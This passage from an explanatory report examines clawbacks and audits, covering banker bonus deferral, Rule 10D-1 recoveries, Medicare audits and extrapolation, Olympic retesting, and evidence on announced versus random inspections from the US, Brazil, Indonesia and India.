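Banks can also replace bonuses with salary. Suppose that competition forces the bank in the example to offer a package worth £200,000 to the banker today. The cheapest such package is a four-year bonus of £218,000, which the banker values at £143,000, plus £57,000 in salary. Under a seven-year rule, the cheapest package is a bonus of £232,000, which the banker values at only £111,000, plus £89,000 in salary. The bank's total cost rises from £275,000 to £321,000, and the banker keeps the extra salary whatever happens to the loans.

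Requiring clawback of bonuses adds nothing in the model, because a bank that has to defer a bonus already has every reason to make it conditional on what it learns in the meantime, and it can avoid a stricter condition by moving pay into salary. Clawback helps only if it extends to salary and competition for bankers is strong. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that capital requirements, which make shareholders bear more of a bank's losses, address the cause of the problem rather than the pay contract.

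### Bonuses and clawbacks as the same contract

A company can promise a bonus for success, or pay in advance and take money back after failure. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) model a company that hires an agent for a project that may not be feasible. In each period the agent either works or shirks, and the company sees only whether the project has succeeded. They prove that the two approaches are interchangeable in this setting, since every contract has an equivalent that only rewards success and another that only penalizes its absence.

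Suppose the project has an 80% chance of being feasible, a period of work on a feasible project succeeds half the time, and each period of work costs the agent 1. The company wants the agent to try for two periods, and nobody discounts the future. The company can pay the agent 2.8 in advance and demand 3 back if both periods pass without success. Or it can charge the agent 0.2 to take on the project and pay a bonus of 3 for success in either period. Under both contracts, the agent ends up with 2.8 after a success and −0.2 after a failure, before subtracting the cost of the work.

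The amount has to be at least 3 to keep the agent working after the first period. An agent who has worked and failed once should lower the estimated chance that the project is feasible from 80% to 67%. Another period of work then has a one-in-three chance of success, so an amount of 3 is worth 1 on average, which just covers the cost of the work. If both sides discount the future, the best version of the contract also takes back a small amount after each unsuccessful period and demands a much larger repayment at the end.

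Halac and colleagues called these "clawback contracts" in an early draft and "penalty contracts" in the published paper. They compare them to publishers' advances, which authors have to return if they fail to finish the book. In the example, an agent who works as intended still fails 40% of the time and must then return slightly more than the advance. The contract removes any reason to shirk, so the company knows that the agent worked. It has to collect anyway, because an agent who expected forgiveness would have no reason to work.

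The equivalence depends on several assumptions that bankers' pay doesn't satisfy, including that the company and the agent discount the future equally and that the agent is able to pay. If the banker is more impatient than the bank, clawback has an advantage. The bank in the earlier example could pay £212,000 at once and demand it back at the end of the fifth year if a fault had appeared. The threat of losing £212,000 in five years deters carelessness as effectively as the promise of receiving it then. But the banker values an immediate payment at the full £212,000, which beats the rival offer of £200,000 without any salary. The bank saves £63,000 compared with its cheapest deferred package.

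The saving disappears, and deferral becomes cheaper, if the bank can recover the money less than about 77% of the time. If it could recover the money only half the time, the bonus would have to be twice as large to deter carelessness.

### How often companies recover pay

Recoveries under Rule 10D-1 are rare so far. The National Law Review published an analysis of SEC filings by the research service Deep Quarry, based on the boxes companies must tick on the cover of their annual reports. In 2025, 235 companies reported correcting an error in past accounts, 90 marked that the correction required them to check executives' pay, and 8 invoked their clawback policies. Another four had not yet worked out whether they had to. The corresponding figures for 2024 were 289, 53 and 2.

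These figures don't show how many recoveries companies avoided. Many corrections leave bonuses unchanged, for example when the bonus didn't depend on the corrected figure. The share of companies that marked a check rose from 18% to 38%, which may mean that companies are still learning how to apply the rule. The figures also don't measure deterrence, since a rule that worked perfectly would also produce few recoveries.

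The counts may become harder to make. In November 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying what companies must publish about pay, in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). The proposal would remove the clawback boxes from the cover, according to Gayed's *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that the proposal would change disclosure but not the duty to recover pay, and that the existing requirements remain in force while the SEC takes comments.

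Critics of clawback also doubt that boards will enforce it. Dickens and colleagues worried that an employer who holds a worker's bond has a reason to find fault. Directors may instead be inclined to overlook it, because they chose the executives, approved their bonuses and must keep working with them. Rule 10D-1 addresses this by making recovery mandatory and requiring companies to disclose whether and how they pursued it. The UK leaves more to the banks. When banks and others asked the PRA to say which failures should lead to pay cuts for more senior managers, it declined to set a threshold, arguing that banks' businesses differ too much for a single one.

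### Honest staff and higher salaries

Bankers can also lose deferred pay through bad luck. Suppose a careful banker's division has a 3% chance each year of a serious loss that nobody could have prevented, and the bank cancels deferred bonuses whenever this happens. The banker would have an 11% chance of losing a bonus deferred for four years and a 19% chance of losing one deferred for seven. A banker who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return, or more of it as salary. Investigations can partly separate bad luck from bad management, but they cost money and sometimes reach the wrong conclusion.

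Under Rule 10D-1, an executive who had nothing to do with an accounting error must still return the excess pay. This is easier to defend than cancelling a whole bonus after a loss, because the executive gives up only money they would not have received if the accounts had been correct. It can still cause hardship for someone who has spent the money in good faith.

The concern about salaries helped to justify the UK's shorter deferral period. The PRA says that banks "could" pay more in bonuses and less in salary if deferral is less burdensome, which would put a larger part of total pay under its rules. Lower salaries would also make it easier for a bank to cut costs in a downturn. Such a shift would fit the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which long delays push pay into salary, but the new rules are too recent to show whether it has happened.

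### From accounting tricks to spending cuts

Before Rule 10D-1, many American companies adopted clawback policies voluntarily, so researchers could compare them with companies that had none. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2012) found that companies had to restate their accounts less often after adopting a policy. Investors also reacted more strongly to their profit announcements, a sign that they trusted the figures more. However, a board that chooses to introduce a clawback may also be tightening its accounting in other ways.

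Chan and colleagues (2015) later studied how managers reach their profit targets. Managers can adjust the estimates in the accounts, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or they can change the business itself, for example by cutting research. After companies adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on adjusting estimates and more on changing the business, and the total amount of profit management did not fall.

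The second method does not lead to a restatement. If a company cancels a £10 million research project, its pre-tax profit for the year is £10 million higher, and the accounts report this correctly. With no error to correct, the executive keeps the bonus even if the company runs out of new products five years later. Shareholders may be worse off than when executives relied on flattering estimates, because those change only the reported figures, while cancelling a project loses whatever it might have produced.

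Executives can lose pay for some of these cuts if the pay depends on a broader, later evaluation. Shares in an incentive account lose value if investors realize that the company has neglected its research, even if no one broke an accounting rule. But this works only if investors notice before the shares vest, and research can take longer to produce results than most executives wait for their shares.

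## Medicare payments and Olympic medals taken back after later checks

Under Rule 10D-1, a company recovers pay only after it has corrected its own accounts. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, pays hospitals first and then sends outside firms to look for mistakes. Olympic officials award medals on the day but keep the athletes' samples so laboratories can retest them years later.

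### How Medicare reclaims hospital payments

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, based on the diagnosis and treatment but usually not on the length of the stay. This makes short stays lucrative. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, reports that they paid twice as much as longer stays relative to their cost, and officials suspected hospitals of admitting patients who did not need to be admitted. In 2011 Medicare directed four private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to review these short stays, each in its own region.

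A contractor runs an algorithm over claims that Medicare has already paid and flags suspicious ones. A nurse or medical coder then requests the patient's file and decides whether the payment was correct. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much and 6% found that it had paid too little. If an admission was unnecessary, the hospital returns the whole payment but pays no fine. These are targeted audits followed by clawback. At the programme's peak, contractors audited 4% of admissions and reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital.

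Contractors could review payments going back three years. They earned a commission of 9% to 12.5% of the money they reclaimed, so they had a reason to find fault, as do employers who hold workers' bonds. Appeals are the main protection against this. A hospital can ask for a new decision and then appeal to higher levels, and Medtrade's *They're Here* says the contractor loses its commission if the hospital wins at any of them. But appeals are slow. The Federation of American Hospitals' *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program*, which presents the hospitals' side, says that a large share of the contractors' decisions were reversed on appeal and that a long backlog built up. In 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

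Medicare has since tightened the rules for contractors, who must now wait until after the second level of appeal for their commission and face penalties if their error rates are high, according to *CMS gives the RA program a makeover with more changes in store* (2016). For disputes about whether a patient needed admission, the look-back period is now six months if the hospital bills promptly.

### What the audits achieved

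Contractors pick suspicious claims to audit, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would confuse the effect of audits with the effect of whatever prompted them. Shi instead compared 510 hospitals near the borders between contractors' regions with their neighbours on the other side, before and after 2011. In that year, one hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while hospitals within 100 miles across the border in Kansas, under a different contractor, averaged 5.42%. For each hospital, Shi measured the contractor's aggressiveness by its audit rate at other hospitals in the same state, which does not depend on anything suspicious about the hospital itself.

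Each extra percentage point of audit rate in 2011 reduced admissions by 1.1% that year and 1.9% the next. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6% by 2012. The savings depend partly on how much money Medicare gave back in the 2014 settlement, so Shi calculated them in two ways. For one extra percentage point, the totals per hospital up to 2015 were:

| | Medicare returned 68% of the money | Medicare kept all of it |
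|---|---|---|
| Contractors' commission | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Spending avoided through fewer admissions | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Savings per dollar of commission | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

Reclaimed money alone gave a return of between $2.60 and $8.20 per dollar. Shi estimates nationwide savings of $9.28 billion from 2011 to 2015. This estimate rests on the strong assumption that hospitals elsewhere responded like those near the borders, which were smaller and more rural.

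Hospitals responded more strongly than the deterrence condition would suggest. With no fine, an audit rate of 4% puts at most $345 at risk on an average payment of $8,617. But contractors concentrated on doubtful admissions, where the risk was higher, and a hospital that returns a payment has already paid for the treatment. Many of these admissions were also probably honest mistakes, which a hospital has little reason to prevent as long as Medicare pays for them. Shi points out that hospitals took about two years to cut back fully, whereas spending usually drops almost at once when authorities move against Medicare fraud.

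Some hospitals bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while doctors are deciding on admission. In total, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-off expense. An extra percentage point of audits raised administrative costs by 1.5% in 2011, but the increase lasted only about a year. Admissions stayed down even when Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014 and 2015, although the estimates for those years are imprecise. The software was still in place, and the three-year look-back meant hospitals could not be sure that an admission in 2015 would escape an audit in 2018.

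Shi also studied whether hospitals had turned away patients who needed care. From 2013, contractors could no longer question the need for a stay that lasted past two midnights after the patient's arrival. A patient who came to the emergency department at 11:30 pm reached the second midnight after 24½ hours. One who came an hour later needed 47½ hours, so that stay was more likely to be audited. In Florida, patients who arrived after midnight became 0.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted. Among patients of medium severity, the drop was 5 points, or a quarter. No group became more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

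This is reassuring, but return visits are a rough measure of health, and the Florida data did not include deaths after discharge. Most of the affected patients still stayed in hospital under observation, which Medicare counts as outpatient care, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if audits led hospitals to send such patients home.

### Billing for a whole population from a sample

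Recovery contractors reclaim only the payments they review. An auditor can recover much more by reviewing a random sample and extrapolating the result to all the claims the sample was drawn from. *Sarasota Memorial Hospital Received At Least $12.1 Million in Medicare Overpayments* describes an audit by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Reviewers examined 100 of the hospital's claims and found errors in 26, with net overpayments of $272,364. Extrapolating from this sample, the inspector general recommended a refund of $12.1 million, about 44 times as much. The hospital disagreed with most of the findings.

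Suppose a hospital has 10,000 claims, and a random sample of 100 contains overpayments of $50,000, or $500 per claim. The simplest estimate for all the claims is $5 million. Another sample might have given a very different figure, so auditors often demand only the lower end of a confidence interval. If overpayments in the sample have a standard deviation of $2,000, the average has a standard error of 2,000 / √100 = $200. The lower end of a 90% confidence interval is then 500 − 1.645 × 200 = $171 per claim, or $1.71 million in total. To demand more, auditors have to review more claims. With a sample of 400 and the same average and spread, the standard error would halve and the demand would rise to about $3.4 million.

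Extrapolation also changes the deterrence condition. If the auditor reviews a share p of the claims, each error it finds costs the hospital R/p instead of R, which in effect adds a fine of R/p − R. The expected loss from a gamed claim is p·d·(R/p) = d·R, however small the sample. With the simple estimate, reviewing 1% of the claims deters a hospital as much as reviewing all of them and reclaiming each overpayment. Becker's argument for rare audits and large fines works unusually well here, because a hospital with thousands of claims can expect to repay roughly what it was overpaid. A doctor with a few dozen claims would run a much greater risk from an unlucky sample.

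Extrapolation magnifies false positives in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one $5,000 claim in the sample of 100, the simple estimate rises by $500,000.

### The dispute over Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients, and the government pays them more for members with more serious diagnoses, so an insurer can gain by reporting diagnoses that the medical records don't support. Ferraina (2026), in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, cites federal estimates of about $17 billion a year in overpayments. Ferraina works for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, and concedes that the agency's last significant recovery from these audits was for 2007 payments.

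In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that allowed it to audit a small sample of an insurer's members and extrapolate the results to everyone under the same contract, for payments from 2018 onwards. The government expected to recover $4.7 billion over ten years, Healthcare Dive reported. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Plan* estimated that the insurer Humana had received at least $13.1 million too much for 2017 and 2018 together. It recommended a refund of $6.5 million for 2018, but because the rule did not cover 2017, it could ask for only the $274,151 found in that year's sample.

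Humana sued, arguing among other things that auditors hold insurers to a stricter standard than the government used to set the payments. Suppose a disease costs $10,000 a year to treat, but a tenth of the people with that diagnosis in ordinary Medicare records do not have it. The average cost per recorded diagnosis is then $9,000, and the government pays insurers that amount. An insurer with the same error rate receives $900,000 for 100 diagnoses, exactly enough to treat the 90 patients who have the disease. If an audit takes back $9,000 for each of the ten wrong diagnoses, the insurer is $90,000 short.

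CMS's earlier policy paired extrapolation with an allowance for such errors, but the 2023 rule removed the allowance. The objection does not excuse insurers with unusually high error rates. With 30 wrong diagnoses, the insurer in the example would have been overpaid by $200,000, although a full clawback would take $270,000.

A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 without settling that question. According to Midpage's *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the judge ruled that the final rule departed too far from the version CMS had published for comment. The government appealed, and the Department of Justice's *Defendants Reply Brief* (2026) argues that the judge applied the wrong legal test. The Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for October 5, 2026.

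CMS has continued its audits and says it will comply with the ruling while it remains in force. It plans to sample between 35 and 200 members per contract. In March 2026 it had not yet decided whether to extrapolate or recover only the overpayments in the sample, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. For a contract with 100,000 members, a sample of 200 covers 0.2% of them. Without extrapolation, the insurer would on average keep 99.8% of any overpayments, and the audits would barely deter it. The inspector general continues to find large overpayments, including almost $180 million to two plans over two years, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*.

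In *OIG*, an article by the trade publisher Becker's, a Humana spokesperson also complained that the inspector general had audited a 2015 plan under a rule "that did not exist until 2023". Anti-doping authorities mostly avoid this problem because they apply the rules in force on the day of the competition and change only the tests.

### Old samples and new tests

Olympic officials seal each athlete's urine in two bottles. A laboratory tests some of it at once and stores the rest. Since 2015, authorities have had ten years to open a case under the World Anti-Doping Code, up from eight.

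Many athletes at the 2008 Games in Beijing and the 2012 Games in London had taken Turinabol, a steroid that East Germany gave its athletes in the 1970s. Tests at the time could detect it for only about a week after the last dose, so athletes knew when to stop taking it. In 2012 Timofey Sobolevsky and Grigory Rodchenkov, chemists at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, described breakdown products of the drug that remain in urine for several weeks. Laboratories could then detect the drug in samples that had passed every test at the Games.

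By July 2016 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had retested 840 samples from Beijing, with 60 athletes testing positive, and 403 from London, with 38 testing positive. Retesting of the London samples continued until 2022, eventually covering 2,727 samples and leading to 73 doping violations, whereas about 5,000 tests around the time of the Games had caught nine athletes. These figures don't show how common doping was, because the IOC targeted athletes who might compete again in 2016 and, later, medallists.

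Storage takes away a cheat's chance to rehearse. An athlete can take a drug, have a private laboratory run the current test every day, and learn exactly when it stops working. Nobody can do this with a test that does not exist yet. If scientists have a 5% chance each year of finding a way to detect a drug in stored urine, the chance over ten years is 40%. In the deterrence condition, d then depends on future science as well as on today's tests. (AI developers can similarly store a model's answers and grade them again with a better evaluator.)

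A hospital's files are also stored evidence, but the hospital writes them and can learn what auditors want to read. An athlete has much less control over what a urine sample contains, provided that nobody tampers with it. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, Rodchenkov, by then the head of the laboratory, helped Russian officials open sealed bottles at night and replace the athletes' urine with clean urine collected months earlier. Later tests could not find drugs in the clean urine, so the IOC had to rely on other evidence, such as scratches on the bottles and Rodchenkov's testimony. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of the 39 athletes who had appealed, because the evidence against them was insufficient.

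It is less clear how well storing samples deters doping. In 2009 the IOC stripped Rashid Ramzi of his Beijing gold medal in the 1,500 metres after a retest found a new form of the blood-boosting drug EPO, yet dozens of athletes still doped for London. The Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilyin won gold at both Games and lost both medals in 2016, after eight years as an Olympic champion. A ban also matters little to an athlete who has retired. A young athlete may reasonably judge that a few years of fame are worth a 40% risk of disgrace ten years later.

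### Medals that arrive years late

After a positive retest, the IOC disqualifies the athlete and asks for the medal back. The athlete can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. After any appeal, the sport's federation corrects the results and the IOC decides whether to move the other athletes up. If a winner is disqualified, the silver medallist can receive gold, the bronze medallist silver and the fourth-placed athlete bronze. Because one disqualification can move several medals, the IOC withdrew 31 medals after the London retests but reassigned 46.

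In the men's 94 kg weightlifting event in London, the authorities eventually disqualified six of the first seven finishers. Saeid Mohammadpour of Iran moved from fifth place to gold, Kim Min-jae of South Korea from eighth to silver and Tomasz Zieliński of Poland from ninth to bronze. Zieliński failed a drug test at the 2016 Games. Moving up the next athlete repairs the injustice only if that athlete was clean, which a clean stored sample cannot prove.

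Honest athletes can also lose medals. Usain Bolt had to return a relay gold from Beijing because a retest found a banned stimulant in his teammate Nesta Carter's sample. Disqualifying a whole relay team for one member's doping gives teammates a reason to watch one another, but they can hardly know everything the others take.

The Canadian weightlifter Christine Girard finished fourth in Beijing and third in London. After retests disqualified lifters ahead of her, she received bronze for Beijing and gold for London at a ceremony in Ottawa in December 2018, after she had retired. The American shot-putter Adam Nelson received his 2004 Olympic gold medal nine years late, in an airport food court. Since 2018 the IOC has let athletes choose a more fitting occasion, such as a ceremony at the next Games. But a ceremony cannot replace the sponsorship, grants and invitations that Olympic champions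 receive while still competing.

Medicare has an easier task, because the money it reclaims goes back to the party that lost it. In sport, a rival bears the main loss, and receiving the medal later repairs only part of it. Sports bodies could hold prize money, but not the victory itself, in escrow until retests are complete. Retesting sooner would help rivals while their careers last, but it would miss drugs that only later methods can detect, and each test uses up some of the urine sample.

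## What people do when they know the audit date

Athletes who knew how long a steroid stayed detectable could stop taking it in time for the Games. People can prepare in a similar way for any check whose date they know. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of American monitors for airborne particles ran only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published each year's dates in advance.

The EPA allowed intermittent monitoring to save money. The monitors draw air through a filter, which staff must collect and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily. If the readings show that a county exceeds the national limits, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new plants must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the federal government can block almost all highway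 projects there.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that are monitored every sixth day. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight they scatter and absorb. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about the difference between weekends and weekdays. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

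Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so few other explanations fit. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous chemicals, which mostly followed the same calendar but were not used to enforce a legal limit. The most convincing test used 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The gap was about 2.1% while they operated, and after they closed it disappeared on the dates when they would have run.

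The gap in pollution between monitoring days and other days disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitoring days without making up for it later. The published calendar did reduce pollution, but a cut of 2.1% on one day in six lowers the average by only about 0.35%.

The gap was much larger when a county was in danger of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% after months in which fine particles averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and vanished when the air was far cleaner. If a county kept up a 7% gap all year and its monitor recorded an average of 14.9, it would pass even though its true average, including the unmonitored days, would be about 15.8.

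Zou doubts that factories organised this among themselves, because they rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments see those readings and share the penalties. In 346 cities and other areas, warnings to drive less and save energy were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and a warning reduces traffic by an estimated 1.5% to 3.5%, so other measures must explain most of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily slow down for a day. The satellite cannot show which plants slowed down, because it measures the whole column of air over a square ten kilometres wide.

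More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did detect a gap at those far from any daily monitor. But a newer analysis by the EPA's inspector general found 9% more soot when monitors on the three-day schedule were off, and about 4% more when some daily monitors were down, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). The 4% may partly reflect the causes of the breakdowns, since a wildfire could both pollute the air and disable a monitor. Breakdowns don't explain the 9%, because those days off were scheduled, so measuring every third day may still leave room for gaming.

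Zou sees practical problems with the seemingly obvious remedy of random dates. Field staff and laboratories need to plan their work, so someone has to know the dates in advance. The local agencies that monitor the air also have a reason to leak the dates, because they suffer if their county fails. Continuous monitoring avoids the problem because there are no dates to leak.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil and Indonesia

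Brazil's federal government chose by lottery which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports that the main study covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some were audited more than once. Because the order was random, researchers could compare municipalities that had already been audited with those that had not. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

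Using a model of politicians' choices, they attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This fits the deterrence condition, in which an audit matters only through its consequences. But the comparison measures the effect of a past audit. It provides little evidence on whether a lottery deters better than a published timetable or selection by investigators, because Brazil's programme did not try those alternatives alongside the lottery.

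In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) varied the audit rate across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Each project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received their funding but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that auditors would certainly come.

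To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the villages had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the cost the village had reported. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team also built test roads without any theft to learn how much loss to allow for.

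On average, 24% of the reported road spending was missing. Raising the audit rate 25-fold, to certainty, reduced the missing share by eight percentage points, or about $700 for a typical road. Olken calculated that this more than justified the cost of the audits. But almost 20% was still missing in the villages that knew the auditors were coming, so the higher audit rate had prevented less than a third of the theft.

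Poor detection and mild penalties probably explain much of the remaining corruption. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom proved theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials caught stealing more often had to return the money in public, a clawback that also brought some shame. The audits also changed the form of corruption, since project officials gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, which an auditor comparing receipts with materials would not necessarily object to.

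The warning ruined the air readings because smoke from an unmonitored day is gone by the time the monitor starts. These audits held up better, since a village that had used too little gravel could tidy its receipts before the auditors arrived, but the road would still be short of gravel.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

In Olken's experiment the auditors worked for the government. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the required measurements. Many auditors had apparently skipped some of them.

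The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

In the experiment, about half of 473 plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so the plant could no longer reward a favourable report. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would choose. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

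Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Engineers took the final measurements about six months after the last audit, so the plants had not simply cleaned up for the auditor's visit. The size of the reduction is less certain, because it depends partly on a few control plants with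 very high emissions. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the random assignment, the new pay and the re-checks as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much the re-checks achieved on their own. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer clues. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year. And when engineers unexpectedly re-checked some plants under the old arrangement, the firms that audited them began to report more accurately for plants under that arrangement. Plants in both groups knew their audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days. The random re-checks could expose an auditor who invented numbers, but an honest auditor might still have measured an unusually clean day.

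### Inspectors who knew where to look

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors to plants, at times and places of its choosing. In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for 480 plants, chosen by lottery, and left it unchanged for another 480. Compliance rose only slightly, though a clear rise would have been expected if inspections had been too rare to deter anyone, or too easy to avoid for plants that the regulator ignored.

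The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. The regulator had concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. Many of the random visits therefore went to plants where there was little to find.

Inspectors who choose which plants to visit can also follow up. In their supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) trace one plant through the regulator's files. After an inspection in September 2008, the regulator ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment within about two weeks. Inspectors returned twice and evidently found the improvement inadequate, and the regulator ordered another closure in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator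 let it reopen in June after one more visit. If inspections had been assigned at random, inspectors would have been unlikely to return at the right moment.

Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also conclude that the regulator knew rather little about which plants were polluting. Both can be true. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators and the regulator can make 20 visits. A lottery would reach two of the violators on average, while a regulator that was wrong about 14 of its 20 picks would still reach six.

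This is strong evidence against replacing inspectors' judgement with a lottery, but it has limits. The experiment added random visits without removing the ones the regulator chose, so the threefold advantage comes from a simulation. The model also assumes that the regulator picks plants in order to reduce pollution. Inspectors who take bribes could use that freedom to protect their clients, and a lottery would then look much better. Even honest inspectors can learn only about the plants they visit, so without some random visits, neither the regulator nor the researchers could have known how the neglected plants compared with those usually chosen.

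### When a warning works better than surprise

The Gujarat inspections cast doubt on choosing plants at random, and Wong, in *Surprise! When do they work best for auditors?*, questions keeping the choice secret. For example, an agency might be able to audit 500 of 1,000 officials, each of whom steals unless at least 80% sure of an audit. If the agency keeps the names secret, all 1,000 see a 50% chance of an audit and steal. Announcing the names stops those 500 from stealing, although the rest then know they are safe.

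The agency could do better still by telling 625 officials that it will audit 500 of them. Each would face an 80% chance of an audit, just enough to deter them all. But if a 30% chance were enough to deter an official, secrecy would deter all 1,000, while announcing the names would free half of them to steal. Secrecy therefore works better than warnings if a moderate chance of an audit achieves most of the deterrence, and worse if most of it comes only when an audit is nearly certain.

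Wong measured this response in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where officials run a large public employment scheme and sometimes bill for work that nobody did. Between 2016 and 2019, auditors visited the officials in random order and did not return to anyone until they had visited everyone. Officials who had waited a long time could be fairly sure that an audit was close, while those who had just been audited could expect not to face another soon.

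When officials thought an audit highly likely or certain, spending fell by 15%, with most of the drop in wages. When they thought an audit less likely, spending did not change detectably. Jharkhand thus resembled the first example. Wong calculates that choosing officials to audit at random and telling every official in advance whether they would be audited would have saved $35 million compared with surprise audits, or 16% of the scheme's annual spending there.

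Nobody has tried this policy, and the figure depends on Wong's estimates of what officials believed at each stage. It also depends on separating stolen money from honest spending, which Wong does with audit reports and administrative records. Wong finds signs that officials changed the timing and type of the spending they stole from as an audit approached. The biggest doubt is whether some of them waited to steal until the auditors had gone, in which case the fall in spending would overstate the money saved.

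Air monitoring in the United States shows another problem with announcing audits. Polluters who knew the monitoring dates reduced pollution on those days, just as officials in Jharkhand reduced their spending. But the EPA also used the readings to judge the air on all the other days, and the warning made them misleading for that purpose. An agency that announces its audits should not treat the audited cases as representative of the rest.

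### How often, how foreseeable and who

People often use "random audits" to mean frequent checks, surprise checks and checks on people chosen by lottery, as if these always went together. The field studies change them in different combinations:

| Comparison | How often checks come | Whether people foresee them | Who is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitors: every sixth day or every third | Changes | Same: published dates | Same: fixed sites |
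| Indonesian roads: 4% or certain audit | Changes | Changes | Same: any village project |
| Gujarat plants: usual or extra inspections | Changes | Not studied | Changes |
| Jharkhand officials: recent or overdue audit | Same: one per round | Changes | Same: random order |

The evidence on frequency is fairly consistent, with more frequent checks accompanying both smaller gaps in air pollution and less missing road money. But the EPA did not assign its schedules at random and tended to check dirtier areas more often. In Indonesia, part of the effect may have come from advance notice of the audit, which villages with the usual 4% chance did not get. In Gujarat, the extra visits went to different plants from the ones inspectors would have picked, so the experiment tested more frequent checks combined with worse targeting, and its weak result does not contradict the other evidence.

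The evidence on surprise audits is thinner, because none of these studies gave some people fixed dates and others random ones while keeping the number of checks and the choice of whom to check the same. Jharkhand comes closest, but the same officials moved from low to high expectations of an audit as their turn approached, and the auditors never tested complete secrecy.

An overseer can also make separate decisions about inspectors' discretion, the secrecy of visit dates and the use of random selection. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could let inspectors choose most of the plants, keep the dates of those visits secret, and pick a few more plants by lottery to find out what the inspectors are missing.

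## Fixed or random inspection dates over a long task

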